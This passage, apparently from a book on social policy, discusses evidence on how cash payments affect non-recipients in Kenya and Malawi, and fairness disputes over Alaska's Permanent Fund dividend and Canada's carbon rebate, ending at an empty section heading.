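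To get round this problem, researchers draw lots twice. The first draw decides which villages take part, and the second decides which eligible households in those villages receive money. The researchers then survey recipients, their unpaid neighbours, and similar households in control villages, where nobody received anything. Only chance separates the groups, so later differences between them should reflect the payments. Subtracting the control villages' result from the recipients' gives the effect on recipients, and subtracting it from the neighbours' gives the spillover. The gap inside the village mixes the two:

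recipients − neighbours = effect on recipients − spillover

The economists Johannes Haushofer and Jeremy Shapiro used this design in an early trial of GiveDirectly's payments. The Center for Global Development, an American think tank, gives the following figures for average monthly household consumption three years after the money arrived. They are in dollars adjusted for Kenya's lower prices, as are most Kenyan figures below.

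| Group | Monthly consumption |
|---|---|
| Recipients | $235 |
| Unpaid neighbours | $188 |
| Control villages | $217 |

After a single round of payments, recipients were consuming $18 more a month than households in control villages, which had received no money, while their neighbours were consuming $29 less. Comparing recipients only with their neighbours, a gap of $47, would therefore make the payments look more successful than they were. Recipients and neighbours together averaged $211 a month, slightly less than households in the control villages.

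The cash may have helped recipients a little and hurt their neighbours. Or the comparison may be flawed, for example because the researchers had more trouble tracing certain kinds of household in some villages than in others. *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (2020), a paper on research methods, treats the estimate of the neighbours' loss as unbiased because the researchers chose both villages and households by lottery. An unbiased estimate is right on average over many repetitions of a study, but a single estimate can still be far off.

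Economists also disagreed about how many people the loss affected. A post from the Center for Global Development argued that if the spillover was real, it must have been the same for everyone in the village. GiveDirectly had paid only about a tenth of the population. In a village of 100 households, the ten recipients would then consume $180 more a month in total, and the other 90 would consume $2,610 less in total. It is hard to see how so few payments could do so much damage. Berk Özler, an economist at the World Bank, considered this argument misguided. The neighbours surveyed were poor households that had qualified for money but lost the draw, so richer households may have lost nothing.

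### Life satisfaction and envy

Haushofer and Shapiro, with James Reisinger, also used the trial to study how neighbours who received no money felt. Recipients got either $404 or $1,525, again by lot, so the total reaching a village depended partly on chance. The researchers could therefore check whether these neighbours felt worse in villages where others had received more.

Özler's review of a 2015 draft of the study, the World Bank's *The unbearable subjectiveness of wellbeing*, reported that neighbours' satisfaction with their lives fell significantly as the payments to others grew. The draft found similar declines in their assets and consumption. An index combining several measures of psychological wellbeing also fell, but by too little to rule out chance. Neighbours did not become less happy, more stressed or more depressed. Most of the effects disappeared over time.

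The researchers explained the result by saying that these questions measure different things. People have to judge their satisfaction with life against some standard, which a neighbour's new roof can raise, but when asked how happy they feel, they may be thinking about what happened that day.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In the 2015 draft, spillovers were larger than the direct effects of the money, so a comparison of all eligible households in paid and unpaid villages would probably have found no benefit. In a 2019 version, neighbours' wellbeing fell by about half as much as recipients' rose. Even that could make the total effect negative. If a payment raises one person's wellbeing by 10 points and lowers that of three neighbours by 5 points each, total wellbeing falls by 5 points.

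Life satisfaction may have fallen because of envy, disappointment at losing the draw, or the neighbours being slightly poorer, rather than because people thought the payments were unfair. The researchers tried to separate the effect of other people getting richer from the effect of the village becoming more unequal, and another economist, Jason Kerwin, took the results to mean that inequality was not the cause. Özler doubted that the trial could show this, because paying only some households raised average wealth and inequality together.

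Özler found the Kenyan result believable partly because he and his colleagues had seen something similar in Malawi. They offered cash to some of the eligible adolescent girls in randomly chosen areas. Eligible girls in the same areas who weren't offered cash showed more psychological distress on a 12-question screening test for conditions such as anxiety and depression. The increase was large enough to cancel out the improvement among recipients. It occurred only among girls in other households. Recipients' siblings felt better, possibly because the money helped the whole family. The cash did not affect schooling, marriage or pregnancy among the girls who missed out, and their distress faded soon after the payments stopped.

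The Malawian result makes it harder to dismiss the Kenyan one as a fluke, but the two do not match exactly. The test in Malawi measured symptoms rather than life satisfaction, and symptoms did not change in Kenya.

### When every poor household was paid

A later trial in the same part of Kenya found much better results for neighbours. In *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022) studied 653 villages. GiveDirectly gave cash to households in about half of them. More than 10,500 households each received about $1,000 at the ordinary exchange rate, in three instalments over eight months. This was 75 percent of a recipient household's annual spending, and the payments totalled more than 15 percent of the annual output of the villages that received them.

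GiveDirectly paid every household in these villages that lived under a thatched roof, which it used as a simple sign of poverty. About a third of households qualified. The researchers used a lottery only to choose the villages, selecting two thirds of them in some areas and one third in others, which let them see whether people gained from having more paid villages nearby.

The surveys took place, on average, about a year and a half after the first payment. The table shows how each group's outcomes differed from what the researchers estimate they would have been without the programme.

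| Outcome | Recipients | Non-recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Annual household spending | $339 higher | $335 higher |
| Annual household income | $136 higher (could be chance) | $225 higher |
| Annual wages | $74 higher (could be chance) | $183 higher |
| Gifts from other households, minus gifts to them | No clear change | No clear change |
| Psychological wellbeing | Higher | No clear change |

Non-recipients were spending 13 percent more than they would have otherwise, almost the same increase in dollars as recipients. Recipients had probably been further ahead in the first months, when they were spending most of the money. The non-recipients' gain came mainly from higher wages. Hardly any of it came from gifts, and they had not run down their savings to keep up with their neighbours.

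This was possible because recipients spent most of the money locally, and local businesses had time to spare. The average business outside farming had only 1.9 customers an hour, and 69 percent of such businesses had just one worker. A miller who spends half the morning waiting for someone to bring grain can serve twice as many people without buying a second mill. Businesses could therefore sell more without charging more, and prices rose by only 0.1 percent on average. Egger and colleagues estimated that each dollar given away added about $2.50 to the local economy, although the margin of error includes figures below one dollar.

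The richer non-recipients gained most. Wiebe reanalysed the data and found that the gains were also larger for households with no previous business income, perhaps because some of them started a business. Since better-off households benefited along with recipients, the programme did not clearly reduce inequality within the paid villages. The effect on inequality may depend on the place and the type of aid. Cerkez, Khan and colleagues (2024) followed 15,000 rural households in Punjab, Pakistan, for four years after a programme gave randomly chosen poor households $620 in assets or cash. Village inequality in consumption fell and stayed lower.

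### Why the two Kenyan results differ

The simplest explanation is that the neighbours' incomes rose in the larger, later trial, whereas in the earlier one they became poorer, if anything. Higher income could make up for some envy, perhaps without anyone realising that the extra customers came from GiveDirectly's money.

The non-recipients also differed between the two trials. In the earlier trial, they were as poor as the recipients and had lost a draw. In the later one, roughly four in five had never qualified, because their roofs were better than thatch. The rest were poor households in villages that received nothing. The later trial could not repeat the earlier test because no one in it had lost a draw and then watched an equally poor neighbour being paid.

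The rule that a household needed a thatched roof to qualify was easy to check, but some people had grounds to dislike it. A family that had gone without other things to buy iron sheets for its roof had disqualified itself through its own effort, much as D did by repaying her loan. The trial found no significant change in non-recipients' psychological wellbeing, so it gives no sign that such families were upset as a group. However, that result combines them with the poor households in villages where no one was paid.

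The result is also consistent with a smaller version of the earlier effect. The study measured wellbeing with an index that combines life satisfaction with happiness, stress and depression. If only life satisfaction fell, as in the first trial, the other measures could have hidden the drop.

The trial found no significant change in non-recipients' health or safety from crime either. One of its researchers, Paul Niehaus, co-founded GiveDirectly and was its president for part of the study, which the paper discloses. The charity has since described early results from a follow-up five to seven years after the payments. It says both recipients and neighbours were still spending more than they would have otherwise, but the full results are unpublished, and its summary covers only spending.

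### Children three years later

In *Cash Transfers and Social Preferences of Children*, Haushofer, Larreboure and colleagues (2023) examined whether seeing a neighbour receive money for no apparent reason teaches children that life is unfair. They used another Kenyan trial, which had given $1,076 to households chosen by lot. Three years later, they surveyed 4,022 children from 1,687 households. Some of these households had received money, some had not but lived near others that had, and the rest were in villages where nobody had.

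They answered questions and played games, with real rewards, that measured how willing they were to help or share with others. According to the study's registration, *The Effects of Cash Transfers on Social Preferences*, the plan was to pair participants with partners of different wealth, which could show whether they treated richer children differently from poorer ones.

The researchers found no consistent evidence that either the cash or living near households that received it made children more or less prosocial. They found some evidence of lower psychological wellbeing among adults and children in neighbouring households that received none.

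By then the programme no longer had any measurable economic effect. If recipients were no richer than anyone else after three years, their neighbours cannot have been unhappy about a current difference in wealth. They may have remembered being passed over, or the money may have done lasting harm to relations between families. Either explanation would fit poorly with the first trial, in which most of the effects on neighbours faded. The evidence for lower wellbeing is also tentative, so the study provides stronger evidence that children did not become noticeably less generous than it does about why some families felt worse.

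### Lotteries and eligibility tests

*Spillover Effects of Transfer Programs* (Baseler, Gazeaud and Snowberg, 2026), a review of many trials of cash and in-kind aid such as food or livestock, may help explain these results. On average, neighbours' consumption and assets hardly changed. But their psychological wellbeing fell in the longer term where a lottery within the village had excluded them, and the fall was concentrated among the poorest. There was no such fall where programmes chose recipients by eligibility.

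Baseler and colleagues conclude that households probably dislike lotteries among neighbours. The result of a lottery has nothing to do with need, effort or loss, so under most of the rules people use to judge fairness, a household that loses has no reason to accept the outcome, even though everyone had the same chance and there was no room for favouritism. Most of the American and Norwegian spectators in the experiment by Almås and colleagues reacted similarly. They cancelled out a worker's lottery win when they could, although both workers had been equally likely to win.

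Özler made the same point in 2015 with an example from his own profession. Suppose a university hires two equally good academics and, three years later, promotes one without explanation. The other will probably wonder what he did wrong. If the university had published a scoring formula and he had fallen just short, he might still be hurt, but he could understand why. He might accept the decision more readily if colleagues in his department had made it and he had had some say in the formula.

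The two kinds of programme are hard to compare, however, because a lottery among poor households excludes poor households, while a test of need mostly excludes people who are better off. If the poorest suffer most from being left out, a test could look less harmful simply because it leaves out fewer of them. The cleanest comparison would be between equally poor people who missed out for different reasons.

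Özler suggested a way to collect part of that evidence. Many governments give each household a poverty score and pay those on one side of a cut-off. Researchers could compare people who narrowly missed a payment with people who had the same score in places without the programme. He noted that economists had done this for income and spending but rarely for wellbeing. If narrowly missing a payment does lower wellbeing, a government could reduce payments gradually as scores improve, so that families with nearly the same score receive nearly the same amount.

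A trial in Rwanda weakly supports the idea that eligibility tests cause little resentment. *Cash versus Kind* (2021) compared a child nutrition programme with cash from GiveDirectly. Only households that had at least three members and were in the two poorest official categories could receive the cash, so the researchers could look for spillovers on richer and smaller households in the same villages. Small payments had no detectable effect on these ineligible households. Large payments seemed to reduce their savings and increase vaccination, with no clear pattern overall. The researchers concluded that there were no meaningful spillovers but warned that they could easily have missed some.

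The number of people left out may also matter. Özler pointed out that in very poor villages almost everyone qualifies for some national programmes, and the few excluded households may feel their exclusion keenly. This suggests that a government cannot always reduce resentment by widening eligibility. When a payment reaches 95 percent of a village instead of 30 percent, fewer people have reason to complain, but each of them has more paid neighbours to compare themselves with and fewer neighbours who were also left out.

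### Is a lottery ever justified?

The first Kenyan results also started an argument about research ethics. Anke Hoeffler, an economist, objected to randomly giving large sums to some poor people and nothing to others. Kerwin defended the study, arguing that the researchers were already testing the effects of cash, so studying envy required no extra harm, and that nobody knew beforehand whether neighbours would be jealous or pleased for their friends.

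Özler agreed with much of Kerwin's case but rejected both of these points. He argued that the trial could have avoided most of the harm by paying every eligible household in some villages and none in others, and that there was some earlier evidence of harm, including his own from Malawi. He said he would now be reluctant to choose at random among eligible people in the same place. The larger Kenyan trial roughly followed the approach he preferred.

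Under that approach, the lottery chooses villages instead of households. Poor families in the unpaid villages had also missed out by chance, and many lived close to people who had been paid, since the average household had seven other villages within two kilometres. They may have minded less because they compared themselves mainly with people in their own village. When a donor has too little money for everyone, the evidence so far suggests that leaving out whole communities does less harm than paying some neighbours and not others.

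Trade Adjustment Assistance came close to a lottery because a petition's success depended partly on which investigator received it, although none of the American schemes drew lots openly. The official reason for a refusal would have concerned imports and customers, but a worker who was turned down might have found it no easier to accept than losing a lottery.

### Would neighbours in rich countries react the same way?

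Villagers in western Kenya can usually tell who has received money. Recipients spent much of it on housing and durable goods such as furniture, and GiveDirectly's staff visited their homes several times to check that they qualified. In an American suburb, people may not know whether the family next door has student loans, let alone whether the government has cancelled them. But they know from the news that borrowers are getting relief, so they compare themselves with borrowers as a group, who may seem less sympathetic than a neighbour or may be easier to forget.

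The payments in Kenya were also very large for the people who received them, worth nine months of a household's spending. In the American trial described in *How Effective Is (More) Money* (Jaroszewicz, Hauser and colleagues, 2024), people in poverty received up to $2,000, or two months of household income for the typical participant. But some transition schemes in rich countries also pay large amounts. The $600 supplement came to about $10,000 over four months, more than a third of what the Cincinnati warehouse worker earned in a year.

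The source of the money probably makes more difference. GiveDirectly's donors lived elsewhere, so the payments cost the neighbours nothing. When a government pays, the people left out may help fund the payments through their taxes. In Cato's poll, support for cancelling student debt dropped sharply when pollsters mentioned higher taxes. Voters can also demand that a government explain or reverse its choice of recipients, which Kenyan villagers could not do with a foreign charity.

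Neighbours in rich countries are less likely to gain from what recipients spend. In the Kenyan study area, about four fifths of the extra spending went on things produced locally. An American who receives $1,000 may spend it on rent, petrol and a phone made in Asia, so little reaches local businesses. Egger and colleagues thought the benefits to the local economy might be smaller even in African cities, which have better transport and trade more with other places. A payment that causes the same envy without raising anyone else's wages would leave neighbours worse off than in Kenya.

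Some evidence from rich countries suggests that comparisons with others affect wellbeing, although most of it does not involve payments. *Local Neighbors as Positives, Regional Neighbors as Negatives* (2016) matched American survey answers about health and happiness with local incomes. People tended to report better health and happiness where others in their postal district had higher incomes, but worse where incomes were higher across the wider metropolitan area. Rich neighbours may bring good schools and safe streets, while a rich region mainly brings higher prices. The study does not show what would happen if neighbours suddenly received money, because rich neighbours had usually been rich for a long time and people had partly chosen where to live.

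An experiment in Finland came closer to isolating the effect of comparing incomes. Researchers told mid-career people how their income ranked within a randomly chosen reference group. This strongly affected their satisfaction with their income and had a smaller effect on their satisfaction with life. The ranking mattered when the group was narrow, but hardly at all when it was the whole country. If this applies to payments, people would care more about a scheme that helped some of their colleagues than about one that helped strangers elsewhere.

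Guaranteed income trials, which pay people a regular sum for a limited period, are a natural place to look for resentment. A large American trial has reported effects on people who did not receive the money, but those people lived with recipients. In the trial, 1,000 people chosen at random received the full payment, and a comparison group of 2,000 received $50 a month. According to *Income Shocks and Intrahousehold Spillovers*, recipients' partners became about four percentage points less likely to have a job. Recipients in relationships trusted their partners less and were less likely to call the relationship happy. A later paper on the trial, *Income Shocks and Intrahousehold Dynamics* (Rhodes, Broockman and colleagues, 2026), found little change in who made decisions or did the housework.

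We can learn little about envy between neighbours from these results, because partners could share the money and some apparently used it to work less. The people whose position was most like that of the losing households in Kenya were the 2,000 in the comparison group. If they knew that others were receiving far more, some may have felt passed over. But the trial measured the payment's effect by comparing recipients with this group, so any disappointment in the group would have looked like a benefit to the recipients.

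## Equal payments to everyone in Alaska and Canada

In the Kenyan trials, neighbours seemed to fare worst where a lottery decided which poor households were paid. A universal payment removes the complaint of being left out. Alaska has paid its residents an equal yearly dividend from oil wealth since 1982. From 2019 to 2025, Canada gave households in many provinces a rebate funded by a charge on fuel. Both payments still caused arguments about fairness. Alaskans have argued about who counts as a resident and whether the government may keep part of the money. Canadians have argued about whether the rebate covered what the charge cost them.

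### From oil revenue to a dividend

In 1967 explorers found large oil reserves on state-owned land at Prudhoe Bay. Alaska's entire budget was $124 million in 1969. In fiscal year 1981 the state took in $3.7 billion from oil, or about $13,600 for every adult, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Zobel v. Williams* (1982).

In 1976 Alaskans approved a constitutional amendment creating the Permanent Fund. It is a public wealth fund, a publicly owned pool of shares or other assets whose returns the government can pay out or spend for the public. The state must deposit at least a quarter of its mineral royalties, lease rentals and similar income in the fund. The Alaska Supreme Court's *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017) says the fund was created to save for the future and to prevent wasteful spending of the state's oil money. Politicians cannot spend the principal without another amendment,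 but they can spend the investment income, which goes into a separate earnings reserve.

The law also has a formula for turning part of that income into dividends. Officials add up the fund's net income over the past five years and take 21 percent of the total, which is slightly more than one average year's income. They set aside half of this for dividends and divide it by the number of eligible people. If the fund earned $2.5 billion a year for five years and 640,000 people qualified, each would get

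0.5 × 0.21 × $12.5 billion / 640,000 = about $2,050

The formula adds up five years, so one bad year on the stock market does not wipe out the dividend. It does not include the price of oil, so the dividend can stay high while the state's oil revenue collapses.

### Fifty dollars for each year of residence

Alaska first planned to pay longer-term residents more. In 1980 the legislature voted to pay each adult $50 for every year of residence since 1959, when Alaska became a state. A one-year resident would have received $50, and someone who had lived there since statehood would have received $1,050.

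This was a version of reward for effort, with effort measured by length of residence. Early settlers had put up with hardship before there was any oil money, and the state wanted to recognise their contributions, "both tangible and intangible". But years of residence are a crude measure of what someone has contributed. A nurse would have received the same as a neighbour who arrived in the same year and had never worked. A person born in Alaska in 1962 would have received $100 less than one who moved there in 1960.

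The Zobels, a couple who had moved to Alaska in 1978, sued. The Supreme Court froze the payments while it considered the case, and in June 1982 it ruled for the couple by eight votes to one.

Alaska argued that bigger payments to long-term residents would encourage people to stay. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote for the majority that paying people for the previous 21 years could not serve this purpose. He added that newcomers are more likely to leave, so a state worried about turnover would pay them more. Alaska also argued that the plan would encourage careful management of the fund, because residents who expected to share the income equally with a much larger population 20 years later might press for risky investments that paid off sooner. Burger found that this could not justify rewarding past years either.

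The remaining purpose was to reward past contributions, which the majority held was not legitimate. If a state could pay people by length of residence, it might also set taxes, university fees or access to government jobs that way. In a footnote, the majority questioned whether long-time residents had produced the wealth. It quoted Representative Randolph, a state legislator, who had pointed out that Alaska could not have built its oil pipeline without the skill and money of newcomers.

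Two of the justices who voted against the plan disagreed about whether rewarding past residence is unfair. William Brennan wrote that length of residence has "only the most tenuous relation" to a person's service to the state. Sandra Day O'Connor thought it could be reasonable to reward people who had stayed through the hard years, especially in a state that had only recently become rich. She objected to the plan because it gave Americans who moved to Alaska a lower status than people already living there.

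The ruling did not require equal shares. Alaska could have paid people according to need, or spent the money on schools.

### Who counts as everyone

In response to the lawsuit, the legislature had passed a plan to pay the same sum to anyone who had lived in the state for six months. The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *Historical Timeline* dates the first cheques, for $1,000 each, to 14 June 1982, the day of the ruling. The state paid 470,897 dividends that year, slightly more than its estimated population, so children must have received them too.

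The switch created few obvious losers. In its first year, the old plan would have paid someone who had lived in Alaska since statehood only $50 more than the equal dividend, and parents now got a payment for each child. Long-term residents gave up more over time, because the state had expected payments under the old plan to grow quickly.

In 1989 legislators raised the residence requirement from six months to two years, but a court reduced it to one year in 1990. Legislators also excluded felons in 1989 and some people with repeated lesser convictions in 1996. In 2001 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled that immigrants who intend to remain in the state qualify. These disputes involved identity and conduct, which also affect judgements about targeted payments. Some of the disputes remain open. Since September 2026, people whose convictions a court has overturned have been able to ask for a review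 of dividends they missed, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026).

### The vote of 1999

In 1999, with oil revenue falling, the state asked voters whether to use part of the fund's investment income to help balance the budget. The Alaska Legislature's *An Act Relating to income of the Alaska Permanent Fund* (1999) set out the ballot question, which promised a dividend of at least $1,700 that year and the next. After that, the dividend would be about $1,340 and grow with the fund. The plan included no income tax.

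Alaska's Democratic governor, Tony Knowles, and most members of the Republican-controlled legislature supported the plan to tap the trust fund, according to Deseret News' *Alaska voters reject plan to tap trust fund*. The vote was only advisory, but the Alaska Division of Elections' *Election Summary Report* (1999) shows that 83 percent voted no, on a turnout of 42 percent.

Opponents appealed to fairness as well as self-interest. In an official election pamphlet among the records of the Alaska Legislature, they asked whether only Alaskans should pay, when more than a million tourists and thousands of workers from elsewhere could contribute too. They also asked whether all Alaskans should pay the same regardless of income. The second objection is a serious one, because cutting everyone's dividend by $500 has the same effect as taxing each person $500. A family of four with an income of $40,000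 would lose 5 percent of it, while a single person earning $200,000 would lose 0.25 percent.

The dividend did not stay above the $1,340 that people had rejected in the vote. It reached $1,964 in 2000, but the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *Summary of Dividend Applications & Payments* shows that it was below $1,340 every year from 2003 to 2006, with a low of $846 in 2005. The formula produced less after the stock market fell, without anyone cutting the dividend. The rejected plan might also have paid less than promised, since its dividend depended on the fund's earnings too.

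### The veto of 2016

Politicians treated the dividend as untouchable until 2016. Oil revenue had collapsed by then and the state had a budget gap of several billion dollars, yet the formula would still have paid an estimated $2,052 per person. Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money, and each eligible Alaskan received $1,022.

Walker said the state was using up its savings and the dividend would disappear within a couple of years without a change. He had first asked the legislature to restructure the fund, but it did not pass his plan. He thought a veto would give nervous legislators political cover. "They can blame me," he said, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *Is it legal for Gov. Walker to shrink Permanent Fund dividends?* (2016).

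Many people objected when Governor Walker cut Alaska's dividend in 2016. The Anchorage Daily News' *Gov. Walker's veto cuts Alaska Permanent Fund dividends to $1,022* (2016) quotes a tweet calling the cut "theft from every person in Alaska". Walker pointed out that the payment was close to the historical average of about $1,150. But most Alaskans probably compared it with the $2,072 they had received the year before. They could expect nearly as much again, so $1,022 looked like a loss.

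Charisse Millett, the Republican majority leader in the state House, had sponsored a bill similar to Walker's plan but still criticised the veto. She said her constituents would have understood a change if the legislature had made it and given them some time to prepare. Her complaint was also politically convenient, since her party proposed no other way to reduce the deficit in its statement that day.

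Democratic state senator Bill Wielechowski and two former Republican legislators sued, arguing that the law transferred money to dividends automatically, so the governor had nothing to veto. The Alaska Supreme Court disagreed in 2017, holding that the 1976 amendment reserves oil money going into the fund but not investment income coming out of it. Unless voters change the constitution again, the dividend "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs". The legislature had approved the money every year since 1982, so the dividend had depended more on custom than on law.

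### A smaller cheque

The legislature no longer follows the formula. In 2017 it set the dividend at $1,100, when the formula would have given more than $2,300, according to Alaska Public Media's *PFD announcement fanfare is gone as dividends are cut in half* (2017). The payment rose to $3,284 in 2022 but fell to $1,000 by 2025. Governor Mike Dunleavy had proposed about $3,900 that year, according to KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025).

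Adjusted for inflation, the 2025 dividend was the smallest in the programme's history. For *4 graphics that chart the purchasing power of your PFD*, White (2025) interviewed the economist Brett Watson, who compared three years when the dividend was around $1,000.

| | 1982 | 2003 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend | $1,000 | $1,108 | $1,000 |
| A typical household's dividends as a share of its income | 9% | 6–7% | 3% |
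| Return drives from Anchorage to Fairbanks that one dividend would pay for | 16 | 14 | 8 |
| Dividends needed to buy a typical home in Anchorage | 120 | about 160 | 390 |

The second row falls partly because Alaskans' other income has grown, and partly because households are slightly smaller, so each receives fewer dividends. But some families still rely on the money. Fortune (2025) described a Fairbanks woman who planned to use her own cheque and her two sons' to cover a $2,600 bill.

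The dividend shrank even though the fund did well. The Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *Half a Century of the Alaska Permanent Fund* (2026) puts the fund's value at more than $85 billion. But the state now depends on the fund for more than 60 percent of its unrestricted general revenue. The corporation's *Alaska Celebrates the Permanent Fund’s First 50 Years* (2026) explains that the state can withdraw 5 percent of the fund's five-year average value each year. If that average were $80 billion, the state could withdraw $4 billion, and a $1,000 dividend would use about a sixth of it.

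Every increase in the dividend therefore leaves less for schools, health care and other services. In 2025 the House wanted to pay about $1,400, but a committee from both chambers voted four to two for $1,000 to help avoid a deficit, according to Juneau Empire's *$1,000 PFD approved by legislative conference committee*. Even at that level, dividends cost $685 million, about half as much as the state's education department. Politicians still seem to think a large dividend helps them win elections. Since 2020, lawmakers had approved larger ones in election years, according to Juneau Empire's *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025).

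In 2026, another election year, the House voted for about $1,500 per person. The final budget again provided $1,000, according to the Alaska Legislative Finance Division. Legislators added a $200 energy relief payment because the war with Iran had raised oil prices and brought the state extra revenue (KSTK, 2026). The total of $1,200 should have bought somewhat more than the 2025 dividend. Without the one-off addition, the payment would have set another record low after inflation.

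### Why Alaskans think the money is theirs

The 1980 law described Alaska's natural resources as belonging to residents "as Alaskans". If the oil already belongs to residents, the dividend is income from their own property, and they don't have to show that they deserve or need it, just as shareholders don't when they collect a company's dividend. This view also explains why some people called the 2016 veto theft, a word few would use for a cut to an ordinary benefit.

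Seeing the dividend as a share of wealth that residents own also makes a means test seem to change what the payment is. In 2025 Representative Zack Fields proposed a flat dividend of $1,000, with nothing for individuals earning more than $50,000 or couples earning more than $100,000. *House and Senate look to limit Permanent Fund dividend to $1,000*, an article on the opinionated news site Must Read Alaska, objected that the dividend would no longer be a share of the state's oil wealth but "a welfare payment". The money saved could have paid for services that poorer residents rely on, but that argument is about need and does not address the objection, which was about ownership.

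The best-known survey measured something slightly different: what people would give up to keep the dividend. *Executive Summary of Findings from a Survey of Alaska Voters* (Harstad, 2017) reports on telephone interviews with 1,004 voters. When asked how the state should fund services, 64 percent preferred raising state income taxes to ending the dividend, up from 29 percent in 1984, according to the Omidyar Network. The Economic Security Project, which commissioned the survey, has an interest in showing that cash payments are popular and received some of its funding from the Omidyar Network.

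Self-interest explains some of this support. Low earners would pay little under an income tax but would lose as much as anyone if the dividend ended, and 72 percent of people with household incomes under $50,000 wanted to keep it. But so did 58 percent of those with incomes over $100,000, as the Basic Income Earth Network's *Survey shows majority support for Permanent Fund Dividend* (2017) reported. A belief in ownership may explain the rest, or people may have grown used to the money since 1984, when the programme was two years old and paid $331.

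Survey respondents chose between higher taxes and no dividend. Legislators have mostly avoided that choice by paying a smaller dividend and not introducing an income tax.

### Canada's fuel charge and rebate

Alaska pays the dividend with money that could have funded public services or lower taxes, but residents never receive a bill for it. Canada's rebate came with a cost that people could see whenever they bought gas.

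Canada's federal government introduced the fuel charge in 2019 to reduce greenhouse gas emissions by making fossil fuels more expensive. It applied in provinces without a carbon price that met federal standards, which by late 2023 were all except Quebec and British Columbia. The government returned roughly 90 percent of the money to households in the province where it was raised. The rebate did not depend on income or fuel use, so a family that used less fuel paid less of the charge and received the same rebate. A second adult received half as much as the first and each child a quarter, so the shares were not quite equal per person. People outside large cities received a supplement.

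This example uses an imaginary couple with two children in an Ontario city, in the year from April 2024. The carbon charge was $80 (Canadian) per tonne of carbon dioxide, which added 17.6 cents to a litre of petrol and 15.25 cents to a cubic metre of natural gas. The amounts of fuel and the $200 for other goods are assumed.

| Item | Canadian dollars |
|---|---|
| Charge on 2,000 litres of petrol | −352 |
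| Charge on 2,200 cubic metres of natural gas | −336 |
| Sales tax of 13% on both charges | −89 |
| Higher prices for other goods | −200 |
| Rebate | +1,120 |
| Net gain | 143 |

If the couple had long commutes and bought 4,000 litres of petrol, they would pay about $398 more and end up $255 behind. The government intended equal rebates to produce unequal results, but someone with no bus service could reasonably feel they had little choice about how much they drove.

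### Misjudging the rebate

To know whether they had gained, the couple would have had to add up the charge on a year of fuel purchases, estimate its effect on other prices and subtract the total from the rebate, which few people do. The costs also attracted more attention than the payment. In 2019 Ontario's government, which opposed the charge, made petrol stations display stickers that showed how much it added to the price but didn't mention the rebate. A court struck down the requirement the following year. Until separate quarterly payments began in 2022, the rebate came through the yearly tax return, where it could look like a slightly larger refund.

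For *Limited impacts of carbon tax rebate programmes on public support for carbon pricing* (2022), the political scientist Matto Mildenberger and three colleagues surveyed the same Canadians five times before, during and after the introduction of Canada's carbon charge. They also surveyed residents of Switzerland, which returns part of its carbon tax as a discount on health insurance. In both countries, many people did not know about the rebate, and people substantially underestimated how much they received.

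The researchers then told some respondents the correct amount for their own household. This increased support only modestly in Switzerland. In Canada it did not increase support and may have reduced it, especially among Conservative voters. Party loyalty predicted people's views of the rebate better than what they stood to gain from it.

One possible reason is that people who know their correct rebate still have to estimate how much the charge cost them. Someone who learns that they received $300 may conclude that the charge cost them more, particularly if politicians they trust have said so. The surveys took place in the policy's early years, before the separate payments began, so they do not show whether those payments improved people's estimates.

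### Which costs to count

Even experts did not agree on whether the typical household gained. The Parliamentary Budget Officer, who provides independent analysis to Canada's parliament, published two kinds of estimate. The first subtracted what households paid in fuel charges, directly and through higher prices, from the rebate, and most households gained on this measure. The second also included the carbon price's effect on wages and investment income, and it showed that the average household in most of the provinces studied would eventually lose. The Liberal government quoted the first estimate, and the Conservative opposition quoted the second.

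In 2024 the office admitted that the second estimate had wrongly included the effects of a separate carbon price for large industrial emitters. The corrected version showed smaller losses, but it did not address critics' other objection, that the estimate compared the charge with a world in which Canada did nothing about emissions and climate change cost nothing. Another policy, such as stricter rules for cars and buildings, would also have had costs, without paying rebates.

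Both calculations were legitimate, but they served different purposes. Families could use the first to check whether the rebate covered their bills. To judge whether the policy was good for the economy, voters needed something closer to the second, with the benefits of lower emissions added. In political debate, each side simply told people that they were better or worse off.

### Heating oil and natural gas

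In October 2023 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau suspended the charge on home heating oil for three years. The exemption applied across the country, but heating oil is far more common in the Atlantic provinces than on the Prairies, where most homes use natural gas. A family in Halifax with an oil furnace would stop paying the charge on its heating, while a family in Regina with the same income and an equally cold home would keep paying because its furnace burned gas.

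The government could defend the exemption on the basis of need, because heating oil cost much more than gas and many users could not afford to replace their furnaces. The exemption was harder to justify as climate policy, since oil produces more carbon dioxide than gas for the same amount of heat. It also looked partisan, because the Liberals held most of the Atlantic seats and very few on the Prairies. Gudie Hutchings, a minister from Newfoundland, made this worse by suggesting in a television interview that Prairie residents who wanted similar treatment should elect more Liberals.

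Saskatchewan responded by refusing to collect the charge on natural gas for home heating from January 2024. Its premier, Scott Moe, said he was asking for the same treatment other Canadians had received. The rebate was still universal, but the exemption had made the charge look targeted, and the comparison between regions was no longer about how much people received.

### The end of the consumer charge

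The Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, campaigned for years on a promise to "axe the tax". Trudeau's successor, Mark Carney, removed the issue before the 2025 election. On his first day as prime minister, in March, he set the consumer charge to zero from 1 April. The separate carbon price for large industrial emitters remained. Households received a last rebate later in April, a few days before the Liberals won the election.

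The charge funded the rebate, so the rebate could not continue without it. Alaska's dividend came from investments, so Walker could halve it and still send everyone a cheque. The source of the money also affected how people judged the payment. Canadians could see the rebate as a partial refund of their own money, and many believed that the government had kept the rest. Alaskans saw the dividend as a gain and mainly noticed its cost when the state ran short of money for other things.

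Better publicity might have helped Canada's rebate somewhat, but the charge had to be noticeable to persuade people to use less fuel, and rising prices after the pandemic made any extra cost at the pump unpopular. Alaska had no such conflict, and its legislators could reduce the dividend a little at a time, or leave it at $1,000 while prices rose, without voting to abolish it.

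## Why some payment programmes last and others are cut

By the 2025 election, neither of Canada's two largest parties wanted to keep the consumer fuel charge, even though, by one official measure, most households gained from the rebate. This fits poorly with the theory of policy feedback, in which people who receive a payment have something to lose, so they vote and organise to protect it, and politicians learn to leave it alone.

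### How a programme creates its own defenders

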